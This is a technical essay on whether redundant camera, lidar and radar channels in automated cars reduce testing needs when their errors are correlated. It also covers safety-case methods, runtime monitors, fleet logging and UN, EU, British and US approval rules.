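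The subsystems need not be perfectly independent, but the argument assumes that any two make the same type of error together at most c times as often as independence would predict, where c is a modest number. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p per hour of a miss, and the same for a ghost, the three possible pairs give a total of at most 6cp<sup>2</sup>, with 3cp<sup>2</sup> for misses and 3cp<sup>2</sup> for ghosts. With c = 1, the car meets the one-in-a-billion target if each subsystem makes each type of error about once in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this reasoning to reduce a billion hours to about 100,000. At 95 percent confidence, the clean-record formula gives roughly 230,000 hours for each subsystem and 3 billion for the whole system.

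Those hours can also come from recordings. They argue that a car's own driving has little effect on what its sensors record, so engineers can run each new version of the perception software on the same data. This works as long as nobody tunes the software to those recordings.

They expect c to be small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works well in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras handle those objects well but struggle in bad weather. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there, and these errors do not reinforce each other in the vote. They also expect fog to make the affected subsystems report danger, which would slow the car, so a needless emergency stop would do little harm.

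The claim about lidar is the weak point, because fog can also keep laser pulses from reaching a real object, making lidar miss it too. If neither the camera nor the lidar detects a hazard, nothing prompts the car to slow down.

### Two channels that can each drive the car

Weast (2020), then a Mobileye vice president, argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* for two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each should be able to drive the car safely by itself. A single channel that merges all the sensors relies on all of them, so mud on a camera or a metal plate that interferes with the radar could disrupt the whole system.

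Weast's goal is one dangerous sensing failure per 10 million hours. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than the goal. A fleet of 100 cars could test each channel in a few months, because showing that failure rate at 95 percent confidence would take 30,000 hours without a failure, or 300 hours per car. The calculation is somewhat cautious, because two independent failures that each last a second would rarely overlap even if they happened in the same hour.

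The 10-million-hour goal is equivalent to 300 million miles at 30 mph, only a little more than Waymo's fleet has driven. Weast calls a direct test infeasible based on a figure of 30 billion miles, which is 100 times as far. Separate channels would still be useful after a software update, since a company that changed only the camera software could retest that channel in 30,000 hours.

This scheme does not count errors that would not change how the car drives, such as missing an object 50 meters off the side of the road or losing one for a single frame out of 60. Weast also leaves out ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, arguing that needless braking is only uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers do not, and phantom vehicles more than doubled the odds of a collision in Nascimento and colleagues' simulated intersection. Weast's calculation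 implies that the car reacts if either channel detects a hazard. If each channel also produced a ghost every 10,000 hours, the car would brake needlessly once every 5,000 hours.

### What a small correlation does to the saving

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much of the saving survives if the channels' errors are correlated. Let q be each channel's failure rate and r the correlation between their failures, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together. The probability that both fail is

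rq(1 − q) + q<sup>2</sup>, or about rq + q<sup>2</sup> when q is small.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) explains that when errors are rare, the correlation r is roughly the chance that one sensor fails given that the other has failed. With a correlation of 0.01, the second sensor works in 99 out of 100 cases where the first fails. If it failed independently of the first, and only once in 100,000 times, it would work in 99,999 out of 100,000 such cases.

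Gottschalk and colleagues start from a German road death rate of at most one per 250 million kilometers. In their most favorable case, automated cars have to be ten times as safe, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. That allows one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometers, which takes 15 billion kilometers to demonstrate. With one labeled image every 10 meters, the test needs 1.5 trillion images. Labeling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

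Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million frames, which people could label for about 40 million euros. The table shows what happens as the correlation rises. The rows for 0 and 0.01 are from the paper, and the others use the same formula.

| Correlation | Allowed failures per channel | Frames needed for both channels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 71,000 km | 52 million | 29,000 times |
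| 0.0001 | 1 in 510,000 km | 376 million | 4,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 5 million km | 3.7 billion | 410 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 37 billion | 41 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 500 million km | 369 billion | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 1 in 2 billion km | 1.5 trillion | None |

With a correlation of 0.01 between channels, testing them separately could in principle take at most 100 times fewer frames than testing the whole system. That falls to about 41 times fewer once each channel has its own test set and has to pass at a slightly higher confidence level. At a correlation of 0.4, both approaches take the same number of frames.

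Majority voting is more sensitive to correlation, because two sensors that are wrong together can outvote the third. In the model Berk and colleagues use, three sensors together make about 34 times fewer errors than one sensor if their correlation is 0.01, but only about four times fewer if it is 0.1. They conclude that tests on real roads are feasible if the sensors' errors depend only weakly on each other.

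Engineers still have to show that the correlation between channel failures is weak. To support a correlation of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, they would need to see one channel fail about 300 times while the other worked every time. But at that correlation each channel is allowed to fail only once in 50 million kilometers, so observing 300 failures would take 15 billion kilometers, the same distance needed to test the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same result by a different calculation for a correlation as low as q itself, which is roughly the level required for the full reduction in testing.

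### Two channels in fog

Errors can be correlated even if the channels don't affect each other. Suppose each channel misses one object in 10,000 in clear air and one in ten in fog, and 1 percent of objects appear in fog. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| Weather | Share of objects | Each channel misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
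| Fog | 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Overall | 100% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 10,000 |

Both channels miss one object in 10,000, and practically all of these joint misses happen in fog. This is about 83 times the rate an engineer would expect from the overall miss rates alone, since multiplying 1 in 910 by itself gives one object in about 830,000. The correlation between the channels' misses is only 0.09, which many people would call weak.

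Majority voting protects the car when conditions make one sensor miss an object, but not when they make two miss it. Adding a radar that works equally well in all weather would therefore not help much. If the camera and lidar both miss an object in fog, they outvote the radar, and the car still misses one object in 10,000. If the car reacted to a detection by any one sensor, the rate would fall to about one in 100 million, but the car would also react to more false detections.

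Software engineers met the same problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to improve reliability. Eckhardt and Lee published a model of it in 1985. Each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a newly written program will fail on it. The probability that two programs written in complete isolation fail together is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the fog example, the squared average is 0.0000012 and the variance is 0.0000988, which add up to the one in 10,000.

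An experiment supported the idea a year later. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than if their failures had been independent.

Different sensors have an advantage over different programs because the same conditions need not be difficult for all of them. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods and showed that these can fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose low sun makes the camera miss one object in ten and fog does the same to the lidar, that each condition covers a different 1 percent of objects, and that each sensor otherwise misses one in 10,000. Both then miss about one object in 4.8 million, which is about a sixth of the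 rate you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. This is the best argument for combining several kinds of sensor, and it applies to every condition that defeats only one of them.

The fog example also shows where Mobileye and its critics disagree. With c = 83, Mobileye's test would grow only about ninefold, to 2.1 million hours per subsystem. With a correlation of 0.01, it would grow to about 180 million hours. The two assumptions differ in what happens as the subsystems improve. If engineers cut every miss rate in the example by a factor of ten, in fog as well as in clear air, c stays at 83 and the correlation falls to 0.009, which fits Mobileye's assumption. But if one object in a million is of a kind that neither subsystem can recognize, those objects make up a growing share of the remaining misses as engineers reduce the others, and c rises toward a million, the value it would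 reach if they were the only misses left. The second case seems more likely at the failure rates that certification requires, because engineers will already have removed the easy errors.

### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between neural networks. They trained pairs of networks to classify small images, either handwritten letters or photos of animals and machines, and varied whether the two networks shared training data, structure and the method for setting initial weights.

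The correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing the networks' structure or initial weights hardly affected it. Training them on separate data reduced it most, from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photos. With separate data, each network misread about 10 percent of the letters. At a correlation of 0.58, both would misread the same letter more than 6 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent if their errors were independent.

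They then sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were, to see whether difficulty explained the shared errors. Among the images with the most uncertain answers, the correlation fell to roughly 0.25 for networks trained on separate data. It was close to 1 where the networks were most confident. Confident mistakes were rare but almost always shared, so a car that relies on a second network to correct the first would seldom catch them.

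Training the networks to make different mistakes had limited success. A strong penalty for shared errors pushed the correlation below 0.3 but also lowered average accuracy from 91 to about 72 percent. The pair did best with a mild penalty, which gave a correlation of about 0.5 and improved joint accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Gottschalk and colleagues came closest to testing different sensors when they had five networks view three-dimensional digits from five different angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.25, but all five networks were still wrong together on about 3 percent of the digits. Given their individual error rates, that figure would have been about 0.1 percent if their errors were independent. The researchers estimate that the lowest correlation they found would reduce testing by at most a factor of ten.

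They call these results preliminary and say they do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically much more than two views of a digit do. The networks were also small and often wrong, so their shared errors may be unlike the rare errors of a good driving system. But the experiments do show that developing systems separately is not enough to assume their errors are independent.

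A company that merges all its sensors in one network, as Waymo does with its sensor fusion encoder, cannot use the argument. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that such a network has no separate channels whose failure rates engineers could multiply, so they have to test it directly.

### Camera and lidar on the same objects

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same real driving scenes and recorded which of them found each object. Their main results cover 187,544 labeled objects in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

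| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Distance, like the fog in the example, can make an object hard for both sensors, because far objects cover few pixels and return few laser pulses. This accounts for part of the overall correlation of 0.40. Some correlation remains at every distance, so other things must also make an object hard for both. The correlation is lowest for nearby objects, which matter most for an emergency stop.

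The cameras and lidar have different weaknesses. The camera alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks, since a cone is easy to see but too small to return many laser pulses. The lidar's advantage over the cameras was also almost three times as large behind the car as in front, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens. These differences make joint misses less common, but they are still more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently.

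The high miss rates do not mean that driverless cars overlook half the objects around them. The detectors were public research models, many of the objects were far away, and a detection counted only if it overlapped enough with the object's real position. A driverless car also tracks objects over time and can safely ignore many of them. The correlations are therefore a poor guide to the rare, dangerous misses that a safety case is about. If the figure of 0.16 for nearby objects applied to those misses, a second channel would reduce them by a factor of about six, not 10,000.

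Cao and colleagues did not include radar or analyze the effect of weather. Mobileye's argument depends on both, because radar should keep working when fog affects cameras and lidar.

### Estimating errors without labels

Labeling is a large part of the cost of such measurements, since a person has to mark every object before the misses can be counted. A fleet collects far more data than people can label. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked whether engineers need these labels. Their method uses Bayesian inference to estimate each sensor's reliability from the data of several sensors observing the same scene. According to *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, they tested it on simulated data.

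Redundant sensors can be checked against one another without labeled data. If the camera finds 1,000 objects and the lidar finds 900 of those, the lidar's miss rate is about 10 percent. But this estimate works only if the sensors' errors are independent. In the nuScenes results, the lidar missed 18.5 percent of the objects that the camera found, while its true miss rate was 39.8 percent. The comparison leaves out the objects that both sensors missed, which are the joint failures.

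A method without labels therefore needs a realistic model of how the sensors' errors depend on each other. In their project overview, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) list the dependence between different sensor technologies among the problems they have not fully solved. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) proposes a procedure for applying the label-free approach to field tests. A sensible compromise would be to label a sample of scenes, including some in which no sensor reported anything, and use it to check the dependence the model assumes.

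### Testing where both channels fail

Engineers can recover part of the saving by testing in conditions where joint failures are common. In the fog example, 1,000 objects in fog would produce about 100 misses by each channel and 10 by both. On ordinary roads, engineers would need 100,000 objects to see 10 joint misses. They can then weight the fog result by how often the car drives in fog, as they would for any other operating condition.

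Werling and colleagues follow this approach for BMW's traffic-jam system. They identify the conditions that affect each sensor, partly through test-track experiments, and estimate failure rates separately for each important condition. They recommend including even a weak influence if it affects several sensors at once. For example, both radar and lidar software can struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so the two sensors can miss the same stopped car even though they work on different physical principles.

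Common causes can also affect more than the sensors. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and, by making the road slippery, lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. An analysis that treated detection and braking as independent would underestimate the risk even if it modelled the sensors correctly.

Once engineers know that fog causes most joint misses, they can exclude it from the ODD, but the car then has to recognize fog. If a runtime monitor detects fog 99 percent of the time and stops the car from driving in it, joint misses fall from one in 10,000 objects to about one in a million. That is still 100 times the clear-air rate, and the monitor's failures may be correlated with those of the cameras it uses.

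Testing by condition helps only with conditions that someone has identified. A rare common cause can produce most of the joint misses and still easily be absent from a test, as in the three-sensor example from Werling and colleagues.

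## Arguing that machine-learned perception is safe enough

Testing a perception channel in each condition produces a miss rate. To decide whether that rate is low enough, engineers need a limit on missed objects, which they can derive from a limit on deaths for the whole car.

### From deaths per mile to misses per conflict

Suppose a company allows one death per billion miles from pedestrians that its cars fail to detect. That is roughly a tenth of the overall death rate on American roads, and the company needs further allowances for needless braking, wrong predictions and other causes. Suppose also that once every 1,000 miles a car comes into conflict with a pedestrian, meaning it will hit them unless it reacts, and that one in ten failures to detect these pedestrians is fatal. The cars then face a million conflicts in a billion miles and can fail to detect the pedestrian in at most ten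 of them, or one in 100,000.

The limit depends on the assumptions. In a busy city with a conflict every 200 miles, it tightens to one miss in 500,000 conflicts. If the company slows its cars so that only one miss in 50 is fatal, it loosens to one in 20,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system misses no more than one conflict in 100,000 takes 300,000 conflicts without a miss, or 300 million miles of driving at one conflict every 1,000 miles.

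Werling and colleagues do this calculation for each hazard. In a simplified example, the car meets a stopped vehicle jutting into its lane once every 50 hours. A car that does not react always hits it, and one collision in ten is fatal. To keep such deaths to one per billion hours, the system may fail in at most one encounter in two million. Some hazards, such as a tree falling just in front of the car, are so rare that Werling and colleagues accept the risk without any countermeasure.

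When they simulated their example system, this hazard alone caused severe or fatal injuries about seven times as often as human drivers do in all situations combined. The main reason was speed, because a faster car detected the vehicle later and needed longer to stop. They solved the problem by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, without changing the perception software.

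### Why scores per image are not enough

Researchers usually score a detector frame by frame, where a frame is one camera image or lidar scan. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 80 percent of frames, and the car records ten frames while it still has time to brake. If the errors were independent, the detector would miss the pedestrian in all ten frames once in ten million conflicts (0.2<sup>10</sup>), a hundred times less often than the limit allows.

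Detection errors persist from frame to frame because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If the detector never recognizes one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because they are crouching, its rate of complete misses is at least a hundred times the limit, yet its score per frame falls only from 80 to 79.9 percent.

A frame score can also count harmless errors. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) describes an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The test compares the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian with the correct box, and divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. A result below 0.5 counts as a false detection. In one image, the detector finds the pedestrian but draws the box too large and scores 0.4, which counts as a false detection even though braking would have been right.

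SMIRK's detector may miss pedestrians within 50 meters in at most 7 percent of frames, and it may also miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-frame sequences. The sequence requirement is stricter, because a detector that missed exactly 7 percent of frames would miss more than once in about 4 percent of sequences if its errors were independent, and in 7 percent if every miss lasted for the whole sequence. Even so, five frames cover only half a second, and a 1 percent failure rate is far higher than one in 100,000.

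### Counting only the dangerous errors

Nascimento and colleagues object that aggregate scores hide particular failures and their consequences. One remedy, which Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, is to set a detection range and limits on uncertainty for each driving scenario, based on the crash risk. With a one-second delay and firm braking, a car needs nearly 80 meters to stop from 60 mph but only about 10 from 15 mph. Missing a pedestrian 50 meters ahead is therefore dangerous at 60 mph, but harmless at 15 mph if the car detects them soon afterwards.

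Weast judges whether an error matters by whether it makes the car break a rule of safe driving, such as keeping enough distance to stop. Well-chosen rules can also make some errors harmless. For example, if an object's label keeps changing, the car can assume the worst reasonably foreseeable behavior. In Tempe, Uber's software instead assumed that an unknown object would stand still.

Pass-or-fail counts treat a late detection as a complete miss, so Werling and colleagues measure the distance at which each channel first locates an object accurately enough. A car braking from 60 km/h at 7 m/s² needs 20 meters to stop. If it starts braking 15 meters away, it hits the object at about 30 km/h, which is much less dangerous than at 60.

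In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) connect errors in individual frames to crashes step by step. They criticize an earlier safety case template for not connecting its claim about crashes per million miles to its claim about the share of images in which a detector finds traffic lights. Their example is a car with a lidar detector approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h.

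The car's tracking software keeps track of an object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. In simulations, a crash became unavoidable only after the car then went about another half second, or five frames, without braking. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the car directly ahead in at least 14 of the frames that the lidar records during the approach, which number 55 at most. Misses of other objects don't count. The table shows the calculation for sparse and crowded scenes.

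| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Share of the calculated risk | 11% | 89% |

Together these give a dangerous series of misses in at most one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues report a final crash probability of 2.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per frame. The car records a frame every 1.1 meters, so this amounts to one crash every 5,000 km, or about 3,100 miles. The real rate should be much lower if the frame errors are independent, because Salay and colleagues assume that a stopped car waits at every intersection, that the approach always starts at top speed and that 14 misses always end in a crash.

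The calculation also shows that more data from crowded scenes would help. These scenes contribute most of the risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because three misses in 67 frames leave a wide margin of uncertainty. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same miss rate, the total risk would fall almost ninefold.

The formula's weak point is that it treats frame errors as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector will probably keep missing an unusual car it has missed once. If one stopped car in 1,000 were that unusual, the real risk could be ten times their calculated limit. They suggest using different formulas for different causes, since rain may disturb each frame separately while a car with a poorly reflecting surface stays hard to detect.

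### What the assurance methods require

Engineers then have to show that the detector meets its requirement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), offers a six-stage process for doing so. The stages define the detector's role in the car, set its safety requirements, prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data that had no influence on its training, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage produces part of the safety case, which consists of 34 documents, data sets and other items. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS assumes a model trained in advance on labeled examples, so it does not cover one that keeps learning on the road.

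*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends existing car safety standards to machine learning. It covers the whole life cycle, including safety requirements, data quality, system design and testing, but gives no details for specific methods such as deep neural networks. Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes someone has already turned the car's risk limit into a performance target for the learned component, a step that Salay and colleagues provide.

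| Method | Evidence on data | Evidence from testing | Monitoring | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Data requirements, and separate sets for development, testing and verification | Results for the model alone and inside the system | A log of erroneous behavior | That the performance target is strict enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Quality and completeness | Verification and validation of the AI system | Design measures that control failures | How the car's risk limit becomes a target |
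| Salay and colleagues | Representative frames for each hazard and condition | Rates of dangerous misses, with confidence limits | None specified; engineers rerun the tests after retraining | That frame errors combine as the formula assumes |
| SMIRK, which follows AMLAS | 4,928 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian | 38 scenarios for the whole system, repeated with random changes | A check for unfamiliar images | That the results hold on real roads |

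SMIRK shows how much work even a small safety case takes. Its ODD is a country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues required the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and wrote specific rules for each quality. For example, the data had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 meters. They trained the detector on three simulated people and kept three others, including the child and the construction worker, for the final verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran that verification.

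This protects well against a detector that has merely memorized its training data. Werling and colleagues go further and recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data, because developers can adapt the software to it even without training on it.

The SMIRK case is weaker on how safe the detector has to be. Borg and colleagues took their requirement of 93 percent accuracy from an example in AMLAS and checked that SMIRK could meet it, instead of deriving it from a limit on deaths. They also ran far too few system tests to show a low miss rate. They reduced 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle to 25 scenarios and added 25 randomly varied copies. Even if all 50 tests passed, they would rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent.

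Borg and colleagues designed those 25 scenarios to cover every pair of conditions. Werling and colleagues show why pairs matter, using invented data in which the angle of a stopped vehicle affects the detection distance only at high speed. In 100 experiments, changing one condition at a time while keeping the others low never revealed the effect, while testing all combinations revealed it in 96. A small set of well-chosen tests can therefore find weaknesses that engineers should measure, but measuring them takes many more encounters.

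Both SMIRK and the lidar example also depend on a complete list of hazards. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. That figure would apply to automated cars only if they crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers do.

### What monitors and fallbacks can catch

A runtime monitor can compensate for some of the remaining misses. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 conflicts, and a monitor detects 99 percent of those misses in time to stop the car. Together they would just meet the limit of one in 100,000.

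A monitor has no correct answer to compare with the detector's output. Cheng and colleagues explain that nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so monitors usually check whether a scene resembles the training data. One method records the patterns of artificial neuron activity seen during training and rejects results that come from a new pattern. Another compares recent data with slightly older data to detect a change in the surroundings.

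Such a monitor may flag a type of vehicle that was absent from the training data. It is much less likely to flag a pedestrian in dark clothes on a dark street if both the detector and the monitor treat the scene as an ordinary empty road. If half of the detector's misses occur in such familiar-looking scenes and the monitor catches none of them, the combination misses about one pedestrian in 2,000. A monitor that relies on the detector's uncertainty has the same weakness, because it cannot catch mistakes the detector makes with high confidence.

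False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it checks ten frames a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, the car stops for no reason about every three hours.

A monitor can even cause a car not to brake for a pedestrian. SMIRK's monitor compresses each camera image, reconstructs it and rejects it as unfamiliar if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The monitor is meant to prevent unnecessary braking, so the car does not brake for an object that the monitor rejects. The monitor never accepts an object after rejecting it, so the car could hit a pedestrian who was correctly detected but rejected for looking unusual.

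Borg and colleagues chose this design because a driver can brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do nothing about sudden needless braking. A driverless car has nobody to correct a miss, so its monitor should usually slow the car when it detects an unfamiliar object.

A fallback system can add protection if it perceives the road separately. BMW's Level 3 system normally drives using a fusion of all its sensors, but its camera, lidar and radar channels also each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two detect a violation, the system switches to a safe fallback path. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues describe, the voting software is simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as tests that run every line and branch of its code.

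The voter's inputs, however, come from neural networks. Werling and colleagues train those networks on separate data to make joint failures less likely, but a condition that blinds two channels also blinds the fallback. A fallback that checks the planned path against the main system's list of objects provides even less protection. It can correct a bad plan but cannot brake for a pedestrian missing from the list. Whatever caused the main system to fail can also prevent a safe stop. For example, a car that loses steering control on a slippery road may not be able to brake well either.

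### What whole-vehicle miles hide

A fallback or second channel that works well can hide failures in what it backs up. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its lidar channel detects a pedestrian, and a faulty update makes the camera channel much worse. The table uses the earlier rates of one conflict per 1,000 miles and one death per ten complete misses, and assumes for simplicity that the two channels fail independently.

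| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Camera channel misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Lidar channel misses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both miss | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Expected deaths per billion miles | 0.1 | 2 |
| Conflicts per million miles in which only one channel detects the pedestrian | 10 | 200 |

After the update, the car kills twice as many people as the budget allows. But the expected number of deaths from missed pedestrians over the next 100 million miles is only 0.2, so the crash record would most likely contain none. Logging each channel's detections would reveal the problem within a million miles, which a fleet the size of Waymo's drives in about two days. In the Apollo tests, lidar similarly hid almost all the effects of a misaligned camera.

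To be useful, the log has to store what each channel detected before the software merges the results, along with the time, the conditions and the software version. It also has to count how often the channels agree, because 200 camera misses among 1,000 pedestrians is a much higher miss rate than 200 among a million.

A disagreement alone does not show which channel was wrong. If only the lidar reports an object, either the camera missed it or the lidar reported something that wasn't there. Later frames often show which, because a real object usually becomes easier to detect as the car approaches. Engineers can then check earlier frames to find the distance at which each channel first detected it. A million miles would provide about 1,000 such measurements for each channel, even if the car never came close to a crash. If a channel missed none of those pedestrians, the log would support a miss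 rate below one in 300 for that channel.

This evidence applies only to the sensors and software that produced it. Werling and colleagues note that cars already on the road usually carry an older generation of sensors. Data from those cars can show how often a hazard occurs, but only test cars that carry a new sensor can show how well it performs. A company whose network merges all the sensors early has no separate detections from each sensor to log. It can run single-sensor detectors in the background, but their misses only indicate which scenes are difficult, not the merged network's miss rate.

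Companies can also investigate the car's emergency responses. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to review every stop a fleet makes because the system can no longer continue safely. If incidents cluster on one stretch of road, the company shuts the system off there. These reviews find problems that the car itself detected, including some that the channels' detections alone would not explain.

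Errors that all channels share are much harder to find, because they produce no disagreement. Suppose both channels miss the same one pedestrian in every 1,000, a hundred times as many as the limit allows. In a million miles, the log would still contain about ten disagreements, as it did before the faulty update, but no record of the one pedestrian both channels missed. If that pedestrian stepped back in time, there would be no crash to reveal the error either.

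Some shared errors are visible in the log. If every channel detects a pedestrian at 10 meters instead of the usual 40, the channels agree, but the short distance shows that something went wrong. To find pedestrians that no channel ever detects, engineers need a source outside the car's own perception, such as human labels on a random sample of recordings, roadside sensors or staged tests. An assessor who uses the log to set prior confidence should include a separate estimate of these shared misses.

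## What regulators ask for and how they have used the evidence

Detection logs, safety cases and mileage records belong to the company that built the car, so outsiders see only what the law lets them demand. The European Union and Britain use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety agency, NHTSA, intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect or a broken rule.

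| Rules | Safety case | Mileage or risk figure | Who judges | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Required | None | National approval authority | Monitoring and reporting |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documents showing no unreasonable risk | Indicative limit on deaths per hour | National approval authority | Monitoring and reporting |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to later rules | None in the Act | Transport secretary | Continuing duties and investigations |
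| US federal rules | Not required | None | The manufacturer | Crash reports, investigations, recalls |
| California permits | In rules proposed in 2025 | 50,000 test miles, in the same proposal | State agencies | Crash reports, power to suspend |

China is still writing its mandatory standards. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), they will build on the UN rules and add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, along with user training to prevent misuse.

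### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules on June 24, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. It should take effect at the end of January 2027, though individual countries can opt out, according to the United Nations notice. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has similar requirements but leaves each country to write them into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the United States and other signatories should then start that process for all or part of the text. A country that decides not to adopt the text has to notify the UN in writing and give its reasons.

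The global regulation requires safety management, a safety case, monitoring, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the rules require the manufacturer's safety case to show that the car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but set no fixed performance metrics.

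The authority then checks the case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, reviewed a draft in which the authority audits the safety management system, assesses the safety case and may run its own tests. The draft also sets out how manufacturers should show that their simulations are credible, including the qualifications of the staff who run them.

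The UN rules for automated vehicles contain little about sensors. University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) calls them technology neutral, so a camera-only car can apply for approval on the same terms as one with lidar. An amendment proposed in June, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, including through redundancy or "diversity of systems". Describing two sensing channels is weak evidence, though, unless the manufacturer also measures how often both miss the same object.

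Machine learning is on the agenda for the next round of UN work. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October paper in which Japan warns that investigators may be unable to reproduce the mistakes of end-to-end systems, where one AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, or find their cause. Another proposal, also listed there, would use the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800, such as completeness and representativeness, as a common checklist. Companies would also check periodically whether road conditions still matched the training data, and re-examine the safety argument if they did not.

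The Netherlands prefers to audit how a company manages its AI, from data collection to monitoring, partly to spare authorities the work of issuing a new approval for every model update. But a well-run process can still produce a bad update, so an authority that stops reviewing updates would need fast, detailed monitoring instead.

### Europe and Britain

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must meet performance requirements, pass tests and also document that the vehicle is safe. The documentation is required because these systems are complex, according to the rules' preamble on EUR-Lex. The authority checks the documents, audits the safety management system and tests the vehicle in selected traffic scenarios.

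Unlike the UN rules, the EU regulation also includes a numerical indicative acceptance criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 40 percent of the American rate in RAND's example. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence from road miles alone would take 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times what Waymo's driverless fleet has driven. In practice, engineers use the figure as a target from which to derive limits for individual hazards, as BMW's engineers do.

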